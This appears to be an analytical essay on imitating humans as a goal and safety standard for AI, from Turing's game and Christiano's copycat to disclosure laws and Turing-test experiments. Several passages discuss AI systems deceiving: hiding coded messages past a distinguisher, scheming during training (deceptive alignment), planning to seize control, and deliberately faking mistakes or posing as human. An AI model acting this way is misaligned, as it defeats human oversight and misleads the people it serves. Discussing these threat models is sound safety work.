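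Roko could insist on exact copies, and some of the replies in the comments seem to, since they count a departure in any circumstance as a failure. If ε is zero, no differences accumulate. But the argument that brains are computers gives much less support to a perfect match than to a very good one, and no detector with finite resources could confirm that a match was perfect.

The other repair is to test the copies together, by requiring that nobody could tell a world run by copies from a world run by people. This would catch accumulated errors, but the requirement is almost exactly Roko's weaker definition of a friendly AI, so the proof would be circular.

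### Christiano's copycat

Earlier writers on imitation were more interested in how to train such systems than in which ones could exist. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) points out that engineers already relied on imitation without thinking of it that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers.

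In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless you would have done so in its place. He thinks some obvious objections have answers. If the user isn't very good at the task, for instance, the copycat can learn from a user who has help from other AI systems.

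He considers it a serious flaw that a machine will usually be unable to match a person exactly. Suppose a human trains a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the blocks over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over just as the human does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches the human in 5% of trials, while stacking them slowly never does.

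Total variation distance leads to almost the same result. A judge who watches one trial is right 100% of the time if the robot always stacks slowly, and 97.5% of the time if it always fails. The judge is also right 97.5% of the time if the robot stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest, as a sensible owner would want. By this measure, the useful robot does no better than the one that always fails. Christiano concludes that an imperfect copycat isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that we wouldn't want that guarantee, because it would rule out stacking the blocks slowly, which the user never does.

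Christiano proposes a partial remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human always completes the task but tries to make it look like the AI's work, while the AI tries to look like the human. A second AI, the evaluator, guesses which is which. In the blocks example, the human could slow down to 10 seconds so that the robot could match a success instead of a failure. Christiano likes this arrangement because neither AI is trying to affect the outside world. The human does all the planning, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely.

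The drawback is that the AI learns only what it and the human can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot won't learn to move at all. The human also has to understand how the evaluator tells them apart. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't. The evaluator learns that anyone who collects a star is human, so the AI wastes its time chasing stars and scores few points. The human can fix this by leaving the stars alone, but only after noticing the evaluator's rule.

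Christiano argues that imitation can exceed human ability, contrary to a common complaint, because a person with AI assistants can do more than a person alone, and an AI can learn to imitate that person and the assistants working together. He thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder than doing the job, which gives a developer who only cares about the job a reason not to use imitation.

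### Differences that the judge cannot see

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a worse case than the clumsy robot, because it is harder to spot. An AI is trained to fool a distinguisher, another program that guesses whether each answer came from the AI or from a human. Suppose the humans always produce photos of cat drawings, and the AI produces similar photos but hides coded messages in them. If the distinguisher can't detect the code, it can't tell the AI from the humans, and nothing in the training discourages the messages.

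Roko admits that using the whole world as a detector is overkill, and suggests that a detector around each person or copy would probably work about as well. The same example is a problem for this suggestion. A local detector might detect only a cat, while somebody on the other side of the world has the key and reads the message. The detector would then miss a difference that shows up elsewhere in the world.

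An alternative is to have the AI assign a probability to each possible answer and score it on the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. This removes the incentive to hide messages, but makes it harder to see when the AI is doing badly in absolute terms. If humans always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the AI never does, a distinguisher can check the solutions, but a middling probability score might mean either that the AI predicts poorly or that people are hard to predict.

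### Krueger's runaway planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argues that an AI trained to imitate people may learn to plan for goals that differ from theirs, which could be dangerous. Because people plan, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations will probably predict their decisions by learning something like human planning, but it shouldn't be expected to learn it exactly.

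Krueger's example is a human who plans over a limited period and an AI that learns to plan without that limit. A factory manager, for instance, orders enough parts for next month. An AI that had learned her planning but not her time limit might try to secure the supply of parts forever, and to stop anyone who could interfere. It could still have predicted nearly all of her ordinary orders correctly. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is, and accepts that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and that designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

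A commenter on Krueger's post argued that an AI indistinguishable from a safe human would itself be safe. If the human lets others correct her and would never seize control of the laboratory by force, an AI that would seize control acts differently from her, and a capable discriminator (the judge) should be able to tell. The commenter conceded that detecting subtler schemes might require a discriminator that could look inside the AI. Krueger answered that he was worried about systems people might build in the coming decades, and he didn't expect anyone to have an ideal discriminator by then.

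Another commenter there doubted that it was clear what the learner would be imitating. The shortest program that reproduces a terabyte of human decisions might be a simulation of the universe with a pointer to one hard drive. That program would then predict the next file on the drive, which isn't the same as predicting what a person would do next.

Michael Cohen was more hopeful in *Just Imitate Humans?* He wanted imitations to supply a workforce, with many copies working under managers as people do in a company. A commenter who thought the idea worth investigating worried that humans, and so imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The commenter also thought someone might build a dangerous AI before anyone could build a sufficiently accurate imitation, because killing everyone probably doesn't require a detailed model of human values. Cohen replied that an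 AI would need to understand human strategy very well to take over the world, so building one that could might be about as hard as building the imitation.

Krueger and Cohen also disagreed about the runaway planner. Cohen thought that a good predictor would soon discard the theory that a person is a ruthless planner, because people don't behave that way. Krueger pictured a neural network that learns in bursts, which might discover planning before it discovered the limits and shortcuts that make planning human, and could be dangerous in between. That seems possible, but it is mainly a reason not to give a half-trained imitator any power.

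### Cohen and Hutter's narrower claim

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments that imitation could lead to human extinction, including Krueger's. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. They consider "indistinguishability from humans" a safe target for imitation training.

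This claim is much easier to defend than Roko's, because the copy can get a lot wrong without causing extinction. If the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 0.001, no event can be more than 0.1 percentage points likelier under one than the other. If a person has no chance of taking over the world in a given year, a copy within that distance has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. That might reassure somebody who runs one copy for one year, but it gives no useful guarantee to a company that runs a million copies, so the problem of accumulation affects this argument too.

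Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from ruthlessly optimal planning. Even people who try very hard, such as engineers who make ever smaller chips, don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed. A model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a small change would make the model fit the data better, an advanced learner would probably make it. This argument works well where the training data includes situations in which the two kinds of planning lead to different behaviour, but it is weaker for situations that no human in the data has faced, such as a real opportunity to take over the world.

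They also consider an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. They reply that producing a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. A part of the AI might work out which emails to send to get a computer built, but the computer won't be built unless something sends them.

Cohen and Hutter's most detailed reply concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019. A deceptive imitator would need one part of its network to predict what a human would do and another part, the schemer, to approve that prediction during training while waiting for an opportunity. Cohen and Hutter argue that the schemer does nothing useful during training, because it approves every prediction.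 Training keeps adjusting the network to improve its predictions, so it should gradually remove the schemer or put that part of the network to better use. They don't regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network, and future designs may be different.

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to AI systems that learn by reinforcement to achieve long-term goals, which they consider dangerous. They want regulators to restrict these systems and treat imitators more leniently. Today's leading chatbots fall between the two. They first learn to predict human-written text, but their developers then train them further by reinforcement, which rewards them for getting results whether or not a person would have done so in the same way.

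## The case against making AI pass as human, and the standards proposed instead

Most of the doubts about imitation discussed so far concern imperfect copies. Other critics object to the aim itself. They argue that a machine that passes as human has to say false things about itself and hide whatever it does better than people, and that it gives its owner a convincing fake person to use on people who never agreed to take part in a test. These critics would rather have AI systems that people can recognise as AI, and many would judge a system by how well it does its job.

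### A contest in pretending

In their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford ask what a player would have to think about to win. Their example is a man trying to pass as a woman in the man-woman game. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, so a woman might say "crimson" where a man would say "red". The man has to know this and deliberately use colour words that a woman would use without thinking. If the woman notices, she can challenge him to discuss magenta, so he needs a plan for that too.

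A machine playing against a person is in the man's position. In the three-party game it also has to persuade the judge that the real human is the machine, so it must track the impression each of them makes. Hayes and Ford conclude that a winner would be "an artificial con artist". They mention a winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the Turing test, that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. This made the program more convincing but no better at conversation.

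Pretending in the game seems defensible because everyone in it expects some. A poker player who bluffs isn't a liar away from the table, and a machine that bluffs a judge might be honest with a customer. But that defence doesn't cover machines meant to be indistinguishable from people at work. A faithful copy of a nurse from Leeds will say yes when a patient asks whether she is human, and will talk about her school if asked. An honest answer would give the copy away, just as it would in the game. Roko's strong-form copy has the same problem.

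Anyone who wants a machine to be both honest and indistinguishable from a human therefore has to exclude some questions from the comparison. "Are you human?" is the obvious one, but a judge can get the same information by asking about childhood, lunch or a bad back. Excluding all such questions leaves a comparison of how the machine and the nurse do their work, which is close to what several of the critics want.

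### Deliberate mistakes

Turing considered the objection that a judge could expose a machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The wrong total in his sample exchange is off by exactly 100, the sort of slip a person makes when carrying a digit.

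The game might also fail a machine that thinks differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it needn't trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well anyway. That is a good reply for his purpose, because he only needed a pass to be evidence of thinking, even if some thinking machines failed. A safety standard also has to be right about the machines that fail, because people will use it to keep them off the market.

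Suppose doctors overlook a dangerous drug interaction in 5 out of 100 prescriptions, and a machine overlooks one in 1 out of 100. On a single prescription, the total variation distance is 0.04, so a judge trying to tell them apart can be right at most 52% of the time. Over 100 prescriptions, a judge who says "machine" whenever she counts two oversights or fewer will be right about 90% of the time. The machine fails to pass as human because it is safer than the doctors, and its developer could make it pass by having it overlook interactions in four more of every 100 prescriptions. The distance would be the same if the two error rates were swapped, so it doesn't show whether the machine is safer or more dangerous than the doctors.

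A defender might answer that people know how to deal with human mistakes. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions and know roughly what doctors get wrong. Suppose a pharmacist catches four of the doctors' five oversights per hundred prescriptions but misses the machine's one because she has never seen that kind of mistake. One dangerous prescription in a hundred then reaches a patient in either case, so the machine is no safer than the doctors. This is a good reason to find out what kinds of mistake a machine makes and train pharmacists to spot them, but it doesn't justify adding human mistakes to the machine's own.

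Hayes and Ford make a broader version of the point about usefulness. Computers are valuable largely for what they do differently from people, and "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless", since there are already plenty of humans. They compare the Turing test with early attempts at flight, when inventors copied feathers and flapping wings because they didn't know which features of a bird mattered. The Wright brothers got further by working separately on lift, stability and control. Aeronautics is considered a success even though no aircraft can land on a branch. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, Robert French (2012) similarly recommends that computers interact with humans rather than imitate them.

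The analogy is a weaker objection to a safety standard than to a research goal. Engineers didn't need aeroplanes to behave like birds, but people who share a road or a hospital ward with a machine need to predict what it will do, and making it behave like a human is one way to help them. Hayes and Ford also complain that the game allows no partial success, since a man who fails to seem feminine in 10% of what he says will almost always lose. An experimenter can avoid this problem by reporting the distinguishing advantage, which shrinks as the imitation improves.

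People can also fail the test by writing too well. Hayes and Ford report that some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs full of information.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about AI deceiving people who, unlike the judge in a Turing test, haven't agreed to it. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett (2023) argued that companies which use AI to make fake people should be liable for the harm. In the passages reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls such fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and adds that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. He argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention can manipulate that consent. Fake people could exploit voters' fears to get them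 to accept policies that make them even easier to manipulate. Or people might stop trusting anyone they meet online and withdraw.

Dennett's comparison with money shows why imitating humans more closely could make things worse. A clumsy forgery hurts whoever accepts it, but if forgeries were perfect and common, nobody could trust even a real banknote. Trust in people could break down in a similar way, even if every fake person behaved well. Suppose a company sends a minister a million polite letters, each from a different invented constituent. Even if each letter is exactly what a real constituent might have written, and no detector could flag it, the minister will be wrong about what her constituents think.

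Roko's argument for safety doesn't cover this case, because it involves replacing people one at a time, which keeps the total number fixed. In Dennett's scenario, someone adds as many fakes to the existing population as they can afford. If one firm added 8 billion perfect copies of people to the 8 billion people already here, and all the copies worked for that firm, the world would be very different from the present one.

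The political philosopher Eric Schliesser called the essay alarmist in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), a reply on the blog Crooked Timber. Readers of Daily Nous thought the essay conflicted with Dennett's own philosophy. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, an approach he called the intentional stance. The readers asked what is counterfeit about a chatbot if it is useful to treat it this way. Another reader answered that Dennett had written about counterfeit people rather than counterfeit believers, and had never thought that everything with beliefs was a person. That seems right, and the letters to the minister would mislead her whether or not the machine believed what it wrote.

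Dennett wanted governments to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He proposed that AI output carry a mark like the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that helps protect them from copying. Phones, televisions and computers would detect the mark and interrupt the output with a warning, and anyone who disabled the marks would face severe penalties. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus received Dennett's manuscript the night before he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus (2026) says that Dennett was right and that the case is stronger three years later.

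### The red flag law

The AI researcher Toby Walsh had already proposed a ban on AI that could be mistaken for a human. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) is named after a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh admits that the railways profited from the law and that it restricted vehicles more than safety required, but he thinks the public had a right to a warning while it got used to a new technology.

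Walsh's own law has two parts. Designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. If you send a bot to buy a car, he doesn't want the dealer's bot to be able to pass itself off as a person. He concedes that pretending to be human might have benefits, such as better interactive fiction and perhaps better companions for the elderly, though he calls the latter use more controversial.

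His most useful examples for the safety debate are about driverless cars. A driver who knows that the car ahead is autonomous can assume that it will stop at a red light, that its radar works in fog, and that it may slow down at a diversion while it finds the route. If she thinks a person is driving, she will expect the wrong behavior. Knowing that the car is autonomous wouldn't help her if it drove exactly as a person would in every situation. The danger comes from a machine that seems human in the situations people have seen but behaves differently in others, which is probably true of every machine that has passed for human so far.

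Walsh also asked Apple's assistant Siri what it was. Siri would neither confirm nor deny being a computer, and when he asked whether it was human, it replied that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered. These answers would have fooled hardly anyone, but he thought they set a dangerous precedent.

Walsh accepted that his law against designing machines to be mistaken for humans would cause problems for anyone running a Turing test, and he expected researchers to move to tests of explicit skills. But he later proposed a new version of the imitation game, and conceded that it conflicts with his law.

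### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

The European Union has since enacted something close to the second part of Walsh's proposal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the duty applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk. An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left this duty in place.

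Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, much as Dennett wanted. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On 20 July, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that will probably shape enforcement. Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that AI agents must disclose both what they are and whom they are acting for. The Commission doesn't accept a generic reference to an "assistant", so Siri's answer to Walsh would no longer be enough. Providers also can't bury the disclosure in their terms and conditions. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that people must receive the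 information no later than their first interaction with the system.

Article 50 doesn't include the first part of Walsh's law. A company may build a system that writes exactly as a person does, as long as users know it is AI. Researchers can probably also keep running Turing tests. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026), which covers the draft guidelines of May, describes an exclusion for scientific research that doesn't apply to systems people also use outside research.

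California has a narrower rule under a state law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial. An earlier California law, which took effect in 2019, dealt with bots whose operators hid what they were in order to sell something or influence a vote.

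Disclosure laws in California and the EU both keep a version of the human judge. California requires disclosure if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The EU lets a provider skip it when the system is obviously AI, and the Commission judges what is obvious from the standpoint of an average consumer. It adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A system that would pass as human therefore needs a label. This is a sensible use of the test, and it doesn't require judging whether the system is safe in other ways.

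A label also does not help people who are attached to a machine they know is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy to talk to ELIZA. Communications of the ACM reported that at an October 2025 meeting in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, Marcus said that people tell chatbots their most private details because they have a kind of relationship with them. Most of those people can already see from the product name on the screen that they are talking to a chatbot.

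### Treating undetectability as the failure

*Dual Turing Test* (Messina, 2025) reverses the goal of the Turing test. The judge still sees replies from a person and a machine and tries to say which is which, but the machine does badly if the judge can't tell. Messina compares undetectable AI to a tumour that the immune system mistakes for healthy tissue.

Both replies must reach a minimum quality, τ, and differ in quality by at most δ, so that the judge can't just pick the worse one. The questions come in three phases, first facts and sums, then wordplay and argument, and finally personal experience and consolation. Messina looks for the judge whose accuracy is highest against the most evasive machine the rules allow. If that accuracy is at least 70%, say, the judge is guaranteed to be at least 70% accurate against any permitted machine.

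As Messina defines the game, however, no judge can have such a guarantee. The machine may give any reply of suitable quality, and a word-for-word copy of the human's reply always qualifies because the quality gap is zero. Any judge who sees two identical replies in random order will be right half the time on average. A guarantee above 50% would need a further limit on the machine, such as a rule that it never sees the human's reply. Even then, the total variation distance would cap the best judge's accuracy. He acknowledges that his bounds assume idealised models and complete knowledge of the machine's options.

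He also proposes training a language model to be detectable. A separate program, the detector, scores each reply, r, for how likely it is to pass unnoticed, and the model earns

reward = −a·D(r) + b·Q(r) + bonuses,

where D is the undetectability score, Q is an estimate of quality, and a and b set their relative weight. One bonus is for exceeding the minimum quality. Another is for staying close to the quality of the human's reply, and a much better reply loses it. The bonus keeps the comparison fair, but it also gives the model a small reason to write no better than a person, which is the fault that critics found in Turing's game. The reward for quality works against it, and the balance would depend on the weights.

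Messina reports no experiment. He suggests starting with 30 questions per phase and two leading models, and lists several ways the training might fail. For example, a model could learn to look detectable during training and behave differently later, or become so bland that nobody wants it. A simpler problem is that people who build bots to deceive voters have no reason to train them this way. Developers who want to be honest can make their systems perfectly detectable much more easily by having them say that they are AIs.

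### The moral Turing test

Detectability alone doesn't make a machine safe, since a robot with a flashing light on its head can still hit someone. Some critics have therefore tried to apply Turing's comparison with humans to moral conduct, as Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) did in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action right and are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Comparing a machine's conduct with a person's offers designers a way to proceed without waiting for them to agree.

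In the first version of their moral Turing test, the judge talks to a human and a machine about morality and tries to tell which is the machine. But someone who cares mainly about actions will find the conversation irrelevant, because talking well about morality isn't the same as behaving well. They therefore considered giving the judge descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, without any details that would reveal which was which.

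The problem of the careful prescriber remains. If people sometimes keep a lost wallet and the machine always returns it, the judge will soon recognise the machine by its honesty. So Allen, Varner and Zinser moved to a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two agents behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than they choose the human. A machine that always returns the wallet now does well even though everyone can tell what it is, so there is no longer a reason to fake mistakes.

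They saw that the comparative standard might be too low. People often behave badly, and we may want machines to do better. An overall score can also hide single actions that no decent person would commit. A machine could behave better than the human in 60 cases out of 100, slightly worse in 39, and in the remaining case let a child drown whom it could easily have saved, and it would still pass. A tester could require that the machine never do worse than the human in any comparison, but that would fail many machines for trivial lapses while still accepting human conduct as good enough.

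Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the Moral Turing Test*, reject imitation of humans as a standard. A machine could pass by deception or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning, and a designer who aims only to match people may settle for less than the machine could do. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* quotes their objection that imitation leaves an "unbridgeable gulf" between the method and the goal. They think the gulf remains even if the test covers everything the machine does, not just what it says.

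The proposed alternative is verification, which means designing a system so that others can inspect its reasoning and confirm in advance that it will act on that reasoning. With a robot that hands out medicine, an inspector would want to establish that it always checks the dose before releasing a pill, rather than compare its record with that of the nurses. Verification is plainly better where it is possible, but most current AI systems are large neural networks, which are much harder to verify than a program whose steps somebody wrote down.

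Critics of the moral Turing test often complain that imitating moral behaviour doesn't make a machine a genuine moral agent. Daniel Estrada, who wrote the paper on fair play, replies that people who work on value alignment don't need it to be one, because they care about what the machine does, and a mindless machine can be dangerous or harmless. But this reply doesn't address the worry about deception, which matters just as much to someone who only cares about behaviour.

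### Recognised and rated higher

In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had a representative sample of 299 US adults read moral evaluations written by humans and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without knowing that any came from a machine. They rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked the same participants which evaluations came from a computer, and their answers were significantly more accurate than chance.

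GPT-4 failed the version of the test that requires indistinguishability, but its results were consistent with passing the comparative version. As a group, the participants could identify the AI and preferred its reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its apparent superiority may have given it away, though they allow for other explanations. Its habits of wording could also have given it away, and a preference for fluent prose might account for some of the higher ratings.

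The ratings concern short pieces of writing about right and wrong. They don't show that GPT-4 would behave well with access to somebody's bank account, and Aharoni and colleagues don't claim that. They worry that people impressed by a machine's moral writing may accept harmful advice from it uncritically. If they are right, the comparative test has a weakness of its own, because a machine could do well on it by being persuasive.

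### Fair play

Estrada takes his alternative from a lecture Turing gave in 1947, three years before he proposed the imitation game. Some critics had argued that machines couldn't be intelligent because mathematicians had proved that no machine could settle every question in certain logical systems. Turing answered that human mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods, and that we forgive them and give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He asked for "fair play" for the machine.

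Estrada reads Turing's imitation game as a way to remove the judge's prejudice against the machine. In his reading, Turing hid the machine and had it imitate a person so that the judge would apply the standards she applies to people. A machine passes Estrada's own fair play test when it meets the standards we already use for humans at the same task, even if it doesn't look or sound human. He thinks this standard also rules out the hostile questioning common in Turing tests, because few intelligent people would do well under it either.

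San Francisco restricted delivery robots on its pavements in 2017. We can judge such a robot as we would a human courier, by whether it gives way to pedestrians and gets the parcel to the right door. It would be silly to ask whether it could pass for human. Estrada suggests borrowing from the law of agency, which bases a lawyer's or accountant's duties to a client on the role rather than the person's inner life.

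He doesn't insist that the standards always be equal, since we might reasonably demand more of driverless cars than of human drivers. Fair play requires only that we notice the double standard and ask whether there is a good reason for it.

There is often good reason to test machines differently from people. Tests for people can be short because examiners take a lot for granted. No driving examiner checks whether a candidate would avoid a parked aeroplane. According to Communications of the ACM, Marcus told the London meeting about an autonomous car that hit a jet on an airport apron because its training data hadn't covered vehicles that don't belong on roads. A car like that might pass an ordinary driving test. Applying the same standard to it would be fair to the machine but would miss the danger. Estrada's principle therefore works best where the standard covers the whole job, and worst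 where it is a brief sample that relies on what we know about people.

### Comparing the work

In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that comes close to fair play in practice. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A professional and an AI model each produce the finished document. Another expert from the same occupation then sees the two without labels and judges whether one is better or they are equally good, but isn't asked which one a human made.

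Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures include ties, so they are a little higher than win rates would be. If a model were exactly as good as the professionals and graders called 10% of the pairs equal, it would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%.

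An expert may still guess from the layout or phrasing which document came from a model. That matters much less than in the imitation game, since a correct guess doesn't count against the model. But if the expert is prejudiced for or against AI, hiding the labels isn't enough to guarantee the fair play that Turing wanted. OpenAI built GDPval to measure economically useful work, and a high score isn't evidence of safety. As with the comparative moral test, a model that wins 83 comparisons out of 100 could do something disastrous in one of the other 17.

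GDPval and the comparative moral test also lack the imitation game's independent way to check a verdict. Turing's organiser knows which witness is human, so a judge can be wrong. There is no equivalent record of which legal brief is better or which action was less moral, so the experts' preferences are the result. If most of them prefer a confident, well-formatted brief with a bad argument, that brief wins. In GDPval, the experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. Defining good work as whatever these experts prefer would be circular in the way Turing avoided.

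Some standards don't need a judge's opinion at the end. A hospital can count the patients harmed by bad prescriptions, and a city can count the pedestrians hit by delivery robots. Verifying that a robot follows a rule also has a correct answer, because it either checks the dose or doesn't. People still have to decide beforehand which harms to count and which rules to verify, and they disagree about both. But they can write the list down, argue about it and add to it after an accident, which is hard to do with an expert's feeling that one document is better than another.

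## Whether judges can tell the difference

Several teams have run imitation games with large language models. Judges identified some models nearly every time, did no better than chance against others, and picked one model as the human far more often than the real person it was paired with. Researchers have provided only some of the evidence needed to tell whether the judges who failed could have noticed a difference.

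### Jones and Bergen's games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyses 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes each, first reported in a March 2025 preprint. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges typed to both witnesses on a split screen and gave their confidence and reasons with each verdict. They did not learn after a round whether they had been right. The median round lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

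The researchers delayed the machines' replies so that instant answers wouldn't give the machines away. They gave every language model a prompt telling it to convince the judge that it was human, along with recent news and other things the human players would know. Some prompts also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona, and the two models that used it, after testing five prompts and seven models.

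The table gives the number of rounds each machine won, including the longer games that Jones and Bergen added later.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
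| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | – |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | – |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 with the persona had a win rate of 73%, and LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, had 56% with it. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 had 36% and LLaMa had 38%. ELIZA had 23% and GPT-4o had 21%. Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass the test when they have the persona.

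The version published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in May 2026 has a more modest title than the preprint, describing a pass in "a standard three-party Turing test" instead of "the Turing test". It also adds 396 games of 15 minutes each, played by another 205 people from Prolific, to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it and won 59% of its rounds.

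The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. Even with 15 minutes, the judges were right about LLaMa only 44% of the time. The effect of the extra time on OpenAI's models is unclear, because the model changed along with the time limit.

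### A pass by default

The undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 rounds. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%. If every judge had tossed a coin, LLaMa would have been picked that rarely or less about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that the undergraduates could tell the difference.

The result is also weak evidence that the undergraduates couldn't tell the difference. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit the data, runs from about 36% to 55%. If the true rate were 36%, undergraduates would identify the human 64% of the time, and few people would then call the AI indistinguishable from a human.

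An experiment of this size can easily miss a difference that matters. If undergraduates could really identify the human in 60% of rounds against LLaMa, about a third of experiments with 108 rounds would still not show that they do better than chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Smaller experiments make it even easier for a machine to pass by this rule, so an organiser could improve a machine's chances by recruiting fewer people. In a test of five rounds, a machine's score is significantly below chance only if it loses all five. ELIZA, with a win rate of 23%, would win at least one round, and so pass, about 73% of the time.

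Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that a generic drug works like the original. A trial with ten patients would probably find no significant difference, even if the drugs had different effects. Regulators therefore ask for equivalence testing, in which the company has to show that any difference is small.

To apply this to the imitation game, the organiser decides in advance how large a difference to ignore, say 10 percentage points on either side of 50%. The machine passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its win rate lies between 40% and 60%. Using a 90% interval keeps the chance of wrongly passing a machine whose true win rate is outside this range to about 5%. None of the results in the table meets this standard. LLaMa comes close in the 15-minute games, where its interval is about 49% to 62%.

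The 10-point tolerance is only an example, and Jones and Bergen didn't set out to meet one. Their results look much better if the organiser cares only whether judges can catch the machine, because a high win rate then doesn't count against it. The data rule out win rates below 40% for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona and for LLaMa with Prolific judges, leaving only LLaMa's result with the undergraduates in doubt.

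Equivalence testing needs more rounds than most experimenters have run on one machine. Even if the judges are guessing, an experiment needs about 210 rounds for an 80% chance of meeting the 10-point standard, and about 860 for a 5-point standard.

### What ELIZA shows about the judges

A large sample doesn't help if the judges aren't trying, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a machine known to differ from humans, as a positive control to test whether the judges could detect a difference at all. The undergraduates identified it as a machine 82% of the time and the Prolific workers 73%, so as a group the judges were not clicking at random.

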